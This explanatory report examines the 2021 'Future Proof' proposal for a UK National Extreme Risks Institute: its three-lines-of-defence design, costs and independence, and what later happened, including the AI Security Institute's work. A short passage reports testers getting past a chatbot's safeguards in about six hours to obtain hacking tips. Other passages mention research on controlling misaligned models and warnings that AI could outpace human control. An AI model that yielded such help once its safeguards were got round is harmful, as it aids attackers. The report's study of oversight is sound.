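# The proposal for a UK National Extreme Risks Institute in the "Future Proof" report

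## Where did the proposal come from, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The National Extreme Risks Institute was a proposed UK public body, independent of the government. It would have assessed the risk of global catastrophes, checked how well government departments had prepared for them and advised them on how to improve. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on such risks, proposed it on 2 June 2021 in a report called *Future Proof*.

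*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made nineteen recommendations on biosecurity, artificial intelligence, government risk management and research funding. The National Extreme Risks Institute was part (c) of the first recommendation on risk management, and the report's summary table does not name it. The table does mention the "three lines of defence" model, which comes from corporate risk management. In a firm that follows this model, the people who run an activity manage its risks, a central function under a chief risk officer oversees them, and an auditor with some distance from the daily work checks both. The institute would be the auditor in the government version.

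Three people led the report. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, in 2020. Angus Mercer, the Centre's chief executive, had been a policy adviser at the Department for International Development. Sophie Dannreuther, its director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work. Sam Hilton wrote the section on risk management. He was a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a former civil servant who had worked on nuclear safety and financial stability policy. Eleven people wrote the report in all, most of them attached to one of those two institutes. The same small group wrote the earlier documents behind the proposal, developing one argument over a year, so the agreement among those documents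 should not count as independent confirmation.

### The risks in question

The report uses "extreme risk" as an umbrella term for high-impact threats with global reach, covering both global catastrophic risks and existential risks. Global catastrophic risks could cause serious loss of life or value across the world. As a rough guide to scale, the report cites research papers that set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Existential risks could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential, with no meaningful recovery. The report uses the term loosely, since it treats Covid-19 as an extreme risk event when urging readiness for the next one, even though the pandemic killed far less than a tenth of humanity. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in February 2021, Hilton set a much lower threshold of thousands of deaths,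 which would include many purely national disasters.

*Future Proof* cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord's earlier evidence to the same Lords committee, *Three lines of defence*, breaks this down by cause. AI that does not share human aims is the largest risk, at about 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural causes together at about 1 in 10,000. Ord called these "rough personal estimates" and added that other experts would differ. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no record to test the figures against. The working paper that followed omitted Ord's note and changed "I estimate" to "I calculate", though the table's caption still described the figures as rough estimates. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Extreme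 risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a post by Ord and Dannreuther about the report, went back to the wording "one rough estimate".

### How the UK assessed risk, and what the authors thought was wrong

In 2021 the UK's main tool for assessing national risks was the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which covered the most serious risks to the country and its interests abroad. The NSRA was classified, and the National Risk Register was its public version. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, coordinated both. According to researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Secretariat had 94 staff in 2020, compared with 330 in the Swiss civil protection office.

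HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) describes how the government assessed risks. Each risk was assigned to one department, following the UK's lead government department model, which makes one department responsible for preparing for each kind of emergency. That department wrote a "reasonable worst case scenario", meaning the worst plausible form of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. For accidents and natural hazards, the department then estimated the chance of that scenario occurring within the next year. Impact was scored from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as human welfare and economic damage, and the scores were combined into one. Independent expert groups and the government's chief scientific advisers challenged the results. Only scenarios that were plausible within two years qualified for assessment.

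Most of the criticism in *Future Proof* goes back to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Risk management in the UK* (2020), a paper by Hilton and Caroline Baylon that drew on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants. The paper mainly criticised the assessment for leaving risks out. Hilton described two filters to the Lords committee. The assessment covered only the next two years, down from five before 2019, and listed only scenarios more likely than 1 in 100,000 years. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of risks from a new technology reasonably well, so their inclusion depended on a very speculative estimate.

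On Ord's figures, the register's two-year horizon is a bigger obstacle to including existential risks than its probability threshold. A 1 in 10 chance over a century, spread evenly, is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the threshold. Existential catastrophe would still exceed the threshold even if Ord's overall figure were a hundred times too high. But a danger that builds over decades is unlikely to show up in a two-year window, and none of the 38 categories on the register's 2020 matrix concerned AI.

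Hilton also argued that assessors leaned too heavily on recent events. Volcanic ash entered the national assessment only in 2012, after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s pointed to the danger. The impact scale stopped at 5, a band that covered anything above 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of economic damage. Hilton estimated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued in the same steps. Planners also chose worst cases partly according to what the state could cope with. Hilton cited the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told MPs in 2011 that a bird flu killing 60% of those infected was the true worst case but "almost unpreparable for", so planners had used the Spanish flu of 1918 instead.

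Another fault was that no central body checked whether the plans departments wrote after the assessment were good, or held anyone to account for them. The plans varied widely in quality. Hilton praised the Thames Estuary flood plan, which adapts to different rates of sea level rise, and contrasted it with the Department of Health's 2011 influenza strategy. That strategy included little on slowing the spread of a disease beyond possible school closures and isolation of the sick. It had no plan for a lockdown, which became one of the dominant responses to Covid-19 worldwide.

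The most quoted piece of evidence is the statement in *Future Proof* that the "most recent" National Risk Register put emerging infectious diseases at up to 100 deaths. By mid-December 2020, the UK had counted 76,287 deaths with Covid-19 on the death certificate. The 100-death figure is in fact from the 2017 register, and chapter 2 of HM Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* had given much the same figure in 2015. The 2020 edition, which was out by early January 2021, dropped it and warned of "significant numbers of deaths" from a future pandemic of a novel virus. Hilton and Baylon were right when they wrote in November 2020, but *Future Proof* repeated the line seven months later without updating it. The error does little harm to the argument, since the 2017 register was the one in force when the virus arrived. Resilience First (2021), a business group, remarked in January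 that some of the Cambridge criticisms still seemed to apply to the new edition, such as its short time frame.

*Future Proof* rated the UK's risk assessment above that of most countries. Hilton reported that civil servants considered the 2017 estimate reasonable on the evidence of the time, but he disagreed, citing a 2016 World Economic Forum report in which a SARS-like disease could kill tens of millions. The researchers' criticism also softened, from calling the assessment "not fit for purpose" in July 2020 to describing "technical shortcomings" in *Future Proof*.

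These faults seem to make a stronger case for an independent institute to check plans than for one to assess risks. Outside experts already challenged the risk assessments, and lengthening the horizon or changing the threshold would have required only new rules. The plans had no comparable scrutiny. The July 2020 researchers thought an audit of preparedness "could well have picked up on problems" in the influenza plans, which is plausible but impossible to test.

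### Three versions of the plan

Parts of the plan had been proposed earlier. In July 2020 Hilton, Ord and Haydn Belfield, also of the Cambridge centre, sent the evidence quoted above to a House of Commons committee. They asked for an independent Chief Risk Officer, whose unit would ideally report to Parliament and to an independent audit body. The November paper repeated the request and suggested that an independent body review the whole NSRA. There was a precedent in Switzerland, where the government asks the Paul Scherrer Institute, a research centre, for a second opinion on its risk assessment.

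Ord combined these ideas in evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, dated 27 January 2021. The same circle had helped to create the committee. Hilton had worked on the campaign for it for Lord Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre. Ord proposed three lines of defence. The first was eight small Risk Ownership Units inside departments. The second was a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, who would have an Office for Risk Management and take over responsibility for the NSRA. The third was the institute. Ord added that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies.

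The second version is a Future of Humanity Institute working paper, *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021). It keeps most of the text and all of the main costs. It looks like a quick revision, since the summary quotes the government's Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy, published that March, while an annex still calls the review "upcoming". The important change is in the second line, where a Chief Risk Officer, a title the group had used in 2020, replaces the Deputy National Security Adviser. The paper gives no reason for the change. The salary (£120,000) and the ten supporting posts are the same, so the job is largely unchanged, but the paper now specifies a power to assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their response.

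The working paper dropped the £5 million and the 20 experts, and *Future Proof* did not restore them. The working paper still let the institute raise its own funds and listed a head of fundraising among its staff, but *Future Proof* removed both. It favoured an endowment, to protect the institute from later spending cuts, and made the institute accountable to Parliament. In little more than four months, a body that donors might have helped to fund became a more conventional public one. That probably strengthened the proposal, since an auditor of government with private backers from a single intellectual community would have faced questions about its independence.

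### Why 2021

*Future Proof* argued that there was only a short window after Covid-19 to put lasting protections in place, because public concern would fade with time like an immune response. Governments prepare after a disaster and then lose interest. Hilton's usual example was financial regulation, which tends to tighten after one crisis and loosen before the next. The report also warned against "fighting the last war", meaning preparing for another coronavirus when the next catastrophe might be something else.

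Future Proof also used Covid-19 to make a financial argument. It put the pandemic's cost to the UK in 2020 at over £300 billion, based on the rise in the forecast government deficit, and compared this with its proposals, most of which would cost a few million pounds a year each. The comparison shows the scale of the possible loss, but the report did not calculate how much of it a Chief Risk Officer or an institute would prevent.

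Government plans were also unusually open to influence. The Integrated Review had promised a national resilience strategy by the end of 2021 and said it should cover low-probability, catastrophic events. An external review of the NSRA's method was under way, and an AI strategy, a review of biological security and a Spending Review were due. Around the time of the report, Penny Mordaunt, the minister who had signed the foreword to the 2020 register, spoke publicly about understanding extreme and existential risks. Ord and colleagues welcomed all this but found it "striking and disappointing" that the Integrated Review barely mentioned laboratory leaks and biological weapons. They wanted the government to act on their recommendations within twelve months.

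## How would the institute have worked?

The institute would have been one part of a larger structure, because someone inside government had to receive and act on its advice. *Future Proof* proposed three lines: departmental units, the Chief Risk Officer and the institute. Ord and colleagues called this their ideal model and said they were open to variations.

### Risk Ownership Units

The government would decide which departments were best suited to manage each extreme risk. Those departments would then set up Risk Ownership Units of two to six civil servants, and ministers would stay accountable for the risks in their departments. Ord's working paper proposes eight units.

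| Unit | Where it would sit | Staff | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department or the new public health agency | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 |
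| Electrical grid | Business department or Civil Contingencies Secretariat | 2 | £182,000 |
| Extreme risks research | UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder | 3 | £248,000 |
| Extreme risk management | Civil Contingencies Secretariat or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 |
| International risk management | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 |

Some of the units would have had narrow remits. The climate unit, for example, would have concentrated on the roughly 5% chance that temperatures rise by more than six degrees. The units would also have had few specialists. Of the 24 posts, eight were for heads of unit and twelve were for coordination with the Chief Risk Officer, the rest of the department or outside scientists, which left four people to run particular projects, two in biosecurity and two in research.

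Ord insisted that the units belong fully to their departments and not become outposts of the Chief Risk Officer. His list fits poorly with that rule, because two of the eight units might sit in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which he also wanted to expand into the Chief Risk Officer's office.

In February 2022, Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, restated the plan without the units in a joint paper published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In that version, the first line of defence is the departments themselves, some of which would need more support and technical expertise.

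### The Chief Risk Officer and the Oversight Committee

The Chief Risk Officer would have overall responsibility for risk management across government and could assign risks to ministers. The officer's staff, the Office of Risk Management, would judge whether departments' plans were fit for purpose and help improve the weak ones. It would also run regular vulnerability assessments, rating how badly a threat would hurt the country given its existing protections and how quickly the threat would arrive. The national assessment already rated likelihood, and Ord and colleagues wanted vulnerability rated alongside it.

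The officer would need authority more than expertise in any one risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience paper compares the officer to a conductor, who isn't expected to play the solos. Ord wrote that the officer must be "very senior", but he put the cost of the post at £193,000 a year with overheads, the same as for a biosecurity liaison officer elsewhere in his paper. That seems low for someone who would have to confront ministers.

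In companies, Chief Risk Officers get much of their authority from reporting to both the chief executive and the chair of a board committee on risk, who is usually independent. Ord copied this arrangement. His Chief Risk Officer would report to the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, and to the chair of an Oversight Committee that would bring all three lines together. In the working paper, the head of the institute chairs the committee. *Future Proof* allows a parliamentarian to chair it instead, and has the Chief Risk Officer report to the head of whichever department housed the Office rather than to the Cabinet Secretary.

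### What the institute would do

The institute would make its own assessments of extreme risks, paying more attention to those that are unlikely but highly destructive. Ord and colleagues took this idea from Switzerland's use of second opinions and hoped it would reduce groupthink. The institute would also audit and red-team departments in areas of particular concern to find flaws in their preparations. It would send its recommendations to the government and the Office of Risk Management, and the Chief Risk Officer would be responsible for putting them into effect.

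The institute would also identify extreme risks that did not clearly belong to any minister. This was needed because, under the UK's lead government department model, a risk that falls between departments may get no plan. Its remaining tasks would be to collate research for decision-makers and to publish a flagship report alongside each NSRA and each Spending Review, when the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Ministers would then have the institute's findings while they were deciding what to spend.

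"Future Proof" suggested that the institute could join the What Works Network, a group of centres that collect evidence on which policies work. The network seems better suited to the institute's research than to its audits, which would often involve classified plans and unwelcome findings.

### An AI risk as an illustration

An invented example shows how the parts would fit together. Suppose researchers discover that a new AI model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The AI unit in the business department should hear of it early, because its job would include following AI progress. It would brief its minister and draft a response. But the biological security unit in the health department would be equally responsible for the problem, and each unit might wait for the other to act. The Chief Risk Officer would therefore assign the risk to one minister, ask for a plan and judge whether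 it was good enough.

The institute might have pointed out the gap between the two departments before the discovery. Once a plan existed, its AI and biosecurity experts would look for ways it could fail. They might ask what would happen if the developer had already let anyone download the model, so that nobody could withdraw it. If the plan didn't cover that case, the institute would recommend changes, and the Chief Risk Officer would have to make sure they were carried out or explain the delay to the Oversight Committee.

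The institute would have no authority over the company, because its remit would cover only the government's own preparations. It could not demand access to the model, fine the company or stop a release, and it could not order a department to change its plan. It could recommend new rules for AI developers, but ministers and Parliament would have to make them.

The working paper proposes only five staff to work on AI, at a combined cost of about £417,000 a year. Three would have worked in the AI unit, two of them as coordinators. The Chief Risk Officer's team would have had one AI adviser, and the institute would have had one AI expert.

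### Staff and cost

Ord proposed an institute with 13 staff and a budget of £1.02 million a year. Six would be subject experts, one each for AI, biosecurity, climate, defence, the electrical grid and the government's management of extreme risks. The others would be a director on £80,000, a research manager, heads of fundraising and communications, an operations manager and two assistants. Each expert would cost £78,960, made up of a £49,700 salary, £6,700 in national insurance and pension contributions, and £22,560 for office costs.

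The equal split among subjects is odd, since Ord himself estimates that AI is a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe this century. The working paper warns that leading AI researchers are leaving universities for industry, and the £49,700 salary would have been too low to attract many of them to an audit body.

The three lines together come to £4.12 million a year: £2.08 million for the units, £999,000 for the Chief Risk Officer's team and £1.02 million for the institute. (These figures fall about £20,000 short of the total, partly because the research unit's three posts add up to £258,000, not the £248,000 listed.) Ord then added £4.14 million a year for the Chief Risk Officer to spend on first projects. He called the resulting £8.26 million plan the minimum viable version.

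The £4.14 million is the total for seven projects in AI, biosecurity and defence. *Future Proof* gives its own costs for most of them under separate recommendations.

| Project | Ord | Ord and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking AI progress | £570,000 | £600,000 |
| Bringing AI specialists into government | £1.62 million | £1.5 million |
| Stress-testing computer and AI systems | £202,000 | £200,000 |
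| Red team for scenario exercises | £788,000 | £800,000 |
| Defence Software Safety Authority | £538,000 | £5 million |
| Biosecurity liaison officer | £318,000 | £1 million, including a leadership council |
| Guidance and training on AI security | £101,000 | No separate price |

*Future Proof* prices the three lines, the Chief Risk Officer and an updated NSRA at £8.3 million a year, without a breakdown. This is almost certainly Ord's £8.26 million, rounded up. If so, the report counts all but £101,000 of the money for first projects twice, and adding up its annual costs gives a total about £4 million too high. The full list comes to roughly £53 million a year, including £35 million for computing power for researchers, so the overlap hardly changes whether the government could afford the whole list. But the institute and the structure around it would then cost only about half of the £8.3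 million.

### Independence and funding

The institute in the working paper would have been a legally separate entity that could raise its own funds. This would have protected it from ministers' displeasure but made it dependent on donors, and one of its 13 employees would have been a fundraiser. The public body proposed in *Future Proof* would have relied on an endowment for the same protection, and its expert staff would have had security clearance.

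Security clearance was the more practical gain, because without it staff could have audited only the public register, which was a summary. However, clearance would not have obliged departments to hand over documents, and neither version gave the institute a legal right to them. Ord and colleagues also did not specify who would appoint the director, who could dismiss them, or which part of Parliament the institute would answer to.

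The proposal does not give a size for the endowment, and the published costs include only yearly running costs. A rough estimate is the annual budget divided by the share of the fund that the institute could spend each year without running it down. At 4% a year after inflation, an income of £1.02 million would need an endowment of £25.5 million. At a more cautious 3%, it would need £34 million. Without the fundraiser, the lower figure falls to about £23.4 million. These sums are small for a government, but the £25.5 million endowment equals about three years of the £8.3 million plan, and all of it would be due at the start.

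### Testing the design

*Future Proof* presents the three lines of defence as standard practice across industry. The model was already in official guidance for the British government when the report came out. In February 2020, HM Treasury announced a new edition of that guidance, *The Orange Book*, in a letter to departments and other public bodies titled *Revision of the Management of Risks*. The edition's annex on the three lines of defence calls them a "simple and effective way" to divide up risk management. The current text, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, updated in June 2025, changes the name to the "three lines model" and keeps the arrangement.

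The Treasury's version of the model works within a single organisation, such as a department. Ord and colleagues added a version for government as a whole, with an officer who could challenge ministers in any department. They could have emphasised this more, since asking the government to extend its own guidance is easier than asking it to adopt a practice from banks. However, *The Orange Book* warns that the model is "not intended as a blueprint".

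The institute also fits awkwardly as a third line under the guidance, because that line is internal audit, and internal auditors work for the organisation they audit. Outside bodies such as the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, count as external assurance, separate from the three lines. An institute accountable to Parliament looks much more like the National Audit Office than an internal auditor. It would therefore depend on Parliament and publicity to get its advice followed, unless the Chief Risk Officer supported it.

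Banking shows how such checks can fail. A commission of both Houses of Parliament examined the industry's standards and culture in *Changing banking for good* (2013). In banks, risk, compliance and internal audit make up the second and third lines. According to the UK Government's *Government response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the commission found that before the financial crisis banks gave these functions less standing than the front-line divisions, yet expected them to control risk for the whole company, which was impossible in most cases. The commission wanted the heads of these functions to have direct access to board members, enough pay to preserve their independence, and protection from dismissal unless every non-executive director agreed.

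The government accepted that approach and called the functions essential to running a bank properly. Both the commission and the government wanted to strengthen the checks, so the episode supports having a Chief Risk Officer as long as the officer has real standing. Ord's plan is weak on this point because the institute's director would earn two-thirds of the Chief Risk Officer's salary, and the plan states no protection from dismissal for either of them. Academics have also debated the model. Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya asked in the title of a *Global Policy* article whether it was "A Robust Organising Framework, or Just Lines in the Sand?"

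If the institute's head chaired the Oversight Committee, to which the Chief Risk Officer would report, the institute would have strong influence over the officer. That might help it get weak departmental plans fixed, but it could not convincingly audit the officer. Its head would share responsibility for the decisions under review, some of which would carry out the institute's own recommendations. *The Orange Book* avoids this problem by keeping governing bodies out of the three lines. The parliamentary chair that *Future Proof* allows is clearly the better option. The 2022 paper calls a clear distinction between the Chief Risk Officer and the independent reviewer "fundamental", but it leaves open who would chair the committee.

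Ord and colleagues answered one objection, that their structure might create a silo cut off from the rest of government. They replied that without a Chief Risk Officer nobody is responsible for risk management as a whole, so it loses out to more urgent business. They saw the problem as "less one of coordination" than of clear accountability, and expected the Oversight Committee to take care of coordination. But their own staffing plan suggests that coordination was a larger part of the problem, since it accounts for half the posts in the units and five of the eleven in the Chief Risk Officer's team. The Institute for Government, a think tank not involved in the proposal, later held interviews and a roundtable with officials and outside experts. It reported that central coordination was weak, and that outside scrutiny was so limited that preparedness was generally tested only when a crisis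 came.

"Future Proof" also offered a cheaper alternative, widening the remit of the National Audit Office to cover the third line, but objected that this would keep the audits and lose the expertise in extreme risks. The objection is not very strong, because the office could hire experts. Six at Ord's rates would cost about £474,000 a year, less than half the institute's budget. Parliament also already uses the office's studies to hold the government to account.

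The independent risk assessments and the search for risks that no department is responsible for would be harder to transfer to the National Audit Office. Its value-for-money studies examine how the government spends public money, and there may be no spending to examine on a danger that no department has planned for. But if the main gap was that nobody checked departments' plans, as the evidence from before the pandemic suggests, the National Audit Office could have filled much of it without a new institution.

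## What else did the report ask for, and what became of it?

The institute and the other lines of defence were only one of the report's nineteen recommendations. Most of the rest concerned AI, biological threats, defence and research. The government has since spent far more on testing AI and on computing power than Ord and colleagues requested. It adopted some of their ideas on biosecurity and only partly adopted their proposals on nuclear weapons.

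### Artificial intelligence

Ord and colleagues asked for £600,000 a year to track progress in AI and its effects on society. The money could have gone to a new unit at either the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, or the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. They wanted another £1.5 million a year to place AI experts in Parliament and the civil service, copying an American scheme called TechCongress. A further £200,000 a year would have paid for stress-testing computer and AI systems from development to retirement, partly by having friendly hackers attack them.

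These requests total £2.3 million a year. The AI Security Institute, the government body that now does much of this work, says its funding is £66 million a year, nearly 29 times as much.

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of a general AI whose aims differ from those of humans, but it did not set up a testing body until 2023. That November, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting earlier in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute took its present name in early 2025.

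Its staff test leading models before and after release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), reported in July that the staff had tested more than 30. They try to get models to help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. They also study whether models behave as intended, how people could control models that don't, and how well models can change people's opinions. In one recent test, a team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The testers pass such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem.

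This work most closely matches the report's request to track AI progress. For example, the AI Security Institute has measured how far models that anyone can download lag behind closed ones at hacking. Two recent downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The government has also hired experts, though not quite where "Future Proof" proposed. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and DSIT ran an exchange programme and a recruitment team for AI specialists. The 2021 report proposed spreading experts across Parliament, the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the data protection regulator, where they could have questioned the systems each body was buying.

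The nearest equivalent to the stress-testing that *Future Proof* requested is a pair of pilots described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In these pilots, AI helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems. The government plans to extend them, but they fall short of the request, which covered every stage of a system's life and included AI systems as targets.

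### The AI Security Institute and the proposed institute

Ord and colleagues designed the National Extreme Risks Institute to examine how ministers and officials had prepared for extreme risks. The AI Security Institute does a different job, examining the AI systems that companies have built.

| | Proposed institute | AI Security Institute in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | All extreme risks | Advanced AI |
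| What it examines | The government's preparations | Mainly companies' AI models |
| Yearly budget | £1.02 million | £66 million |
| Staff | 13 | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Pay for experts | £49,700 | Up to £145,000, excluding senior leaders |
| Accountable to | Parliament | Ministers |
| Access to evidence | Security clearance, but no legal right to documents | Agreements with companies, but no legal right to models |

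The two jobs overlap a little. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. This work is part of government preparedness, but the AI Security Institute's staff are helping to write the plan, so they could not audit it independently.

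The institute has also moved closer to ministers. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. That may give its findings more weight, but the Cabinet Office coordinated the national risk assessment in 2021, and an auditor of the country's preparations would need some independence from that department.

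Even so, the institute can give ministers alarming advice. In late November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham's office published the letter the next day, and Burnham read from it to a parliamentary committee. But the letter was about technology that companies are building, and it supported the international agreement that Burnham wanted. A finding that the government's own plans were poor would test the institute's independence more.

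A more immediate weakness is that the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House reportedly asked AI companies in September to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of legal powers over model access and the lack of a power to stop dangerous development or use.

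Accounts differ on how much the companies share. The institute says it has privileged access to their development approaches, while The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. Either way, the companies decide what to disclose, and the proposed institute would have had much the same problem with government departments. The 17-day interruption suggests that omitting a legal right to documents was a serious mistake.

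### Computing power and research

The report's largest request was £35 million a year for free or subsidised computing power. Ord and colleagues argued that the best AI research needed more computing power than universities could afford, which pushed academics towards short-term work. They wanted to reserve the money for AI safety research and socially beneficial uses such as medical diagnosis. Researchers could also have used the computing power to audit commercial AI systems, a job the government later gave to the AI Security Institute.

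The government has built far more computing capacity than this. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025 as part of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing for AI research. The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing from this pool and a related supercomputer programme, enough to have paid for the 2021 fund for about 43 years.

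However, the comparison overstates how far the government met the request, because the pool also serves research unrelated to safety. Spending on the pool is also hard to separate from other AI spending. In May 2026, a budget memorandum from DSIT (2026) showed a £150.3 million rise in capital spending by the unit responsible, mainly for the AI Research Resource and an investment programme that buys stakes in British AI companies, but it gave no separate figure for either.

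Ord and colleagues also wanted more public money for technical AI safety research but named no sum. They divided the subject into four areas:

- alignment, or training a system to pursue the goals its designers intended
- robustness, or making it behave well in unfamiliar conditions or under attack
- interpretability, or understanding its internal workings
- assurance, or obtaining strong evidence that it is reliable enough for high-stakes use.

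The AI Security Institute now offers more than £15 million in grants, as well as doing its own research on alignment and control.

On the day the report launched, Haydn Belfield, who wrote its section on research funding, and Tildy Stokes, a consultant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, published *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*. They cited Ord's estimate that the whole world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk, less than it spent each year on ice cream. The AI Security Institute alone now has £66 million a year (about $88 million), nearly as much as Ord's estimate for the whole world, though not all of its work concerns existential risk.

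The report gave no price for its other research requests either. It asked for medical technologies that would be effective against a new disease, unlike lockdowns, and quick to deploy, unlike vaccines. It also asked for better forecasting of events further ahead, perhaps through Cosmic Bazaar, the civil service's internal forecasting platform. Ord and colleagues also urged more caution over "gain of function" research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them.

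### Defence and nuclear weapons

Ord and colleagues wanted the Ministry of Defence to promise to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. There had already been several near misses, and they thought automation would make an accidental launch more likely without matching benefits. They also wanted the UK to renounce cyber operations against the nuclear control systems of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even to gather intelligence, and to persuade other states to accept the same rules.

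The government's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 gave a narrower assurance that nuclear weapons would remain under human political control at all times, regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems. Under that policy, a person must decide whether to launch, but software could still sort the warnings that reach that person. A complete ban would remove the danger of a false alarm from such software, among other dangers.

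The report also criticised the ministry's definition of an autonomous weapon, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". That is close to human-level intelligence, and no weapon in development would have met the definition. Other countries used lower thresholds, so British diplomats in arms control talks were discussing something different from everyone else. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons was still asking the government to adopt a workable definition.

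Ord and colleagues also proposed a Defence Software Safety Authority, at £5 million a year. It would have been a new branch of the military's safety regulator, covering software and AI alongside the existing branches for land systems, explosives, medical services and nuclear safety. It would have made named senior officials responsible for mistakes in buying software and AI systems. The AI Security Institute is a poor substitute, because its published research covers the misuse and control of general AI models, not the safety of particular weapons.

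### Biosecurity

Ord and colleagues gave biosecurity their lowest rating for government attention, between amber and red. They wanted to make one body responsible for preparing for all biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, at a cost of £1 million a year. Ideally this would be a new National Centre for Biosecurity. A parliamentary committee had recommended a similar centre in December 2020, but the government had not accepted the idea, so the report allowed for the new UK Health Security Agency to do the work instead.

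"Future Proof" also asked for another £1 million a year to fund a Biosecurity Leadership Council, in which officials, academics and businesses would develop policy together, and an officer to connect biologists with the security services. The government's Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 established a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, the closest match in name to anything the report requested. The similar name doesn't prove that the report influenced the government, because the UK already had a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which the report suggested as a model.

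The report's £3 million prize was for software to support clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens. Doctors could use it when ordinary tests find nothing. In the first Covid-19 patients, it would have shown a virus related to SARS but clearly new. Ord and colleagues said that prizes are about ten times as cost-effective as ordinary research projects, partly because contestants overestimate their chances and spend their own money. They gave no source for that figure. Testing would have cost more than the prize, at £10 million a year for 100,000 patients, based on their estimate of £100 a sample.

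The last biosecurity request was that companies selling made-to-order DNA check every order, including those from abroad, for dangerous pathogens. The report also called for controls on desktop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. It allowed for self-regulation if that covered the whole industry, and called for legislation otherwise. The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance was voluntary. Voluntary screening protects less than the share of participating companies suggests, because someone planning an attack can look for a company that doesn't screen.

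### The Treasury, the electrical grid and a treaty

The Green Book is the Treasury's guide to judging whether a policy is worth its cost. Its discount rate reduces the value of future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year. Ord and colleagues wanted a lower rate that would also fall faster over the long term. In particular, they wanted to remove "pure time preference", which counts a benefit as less valuable simply because it comes later.

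The Treasury has used a standard formula for the rate:

discount rate = time preference and risk + (value of extra income × growth)

The discount rate is 1.5% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%. Pure time preference accounts for 0.5 points of the 1.5%, so removing it would lower the rate to 3%. This change would affect every long-term project in government, but it would only modestly raise the present value of preventing £1 billion of damage in thirty years, from about £356 million to £412 million.

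Their other objection to the formula, which matters more for extreme risks, is that a catastrophe could make people poorer. The growth term assumes that people in the future will be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them. If incomes instead shrank by 1% a year, the formula would give a rate of only 0.5%, and the £1 billion would be worth about £861 million today. Ord and colleagues wanted the Green Book to be clear that its usual rate doesn't work for such cases.

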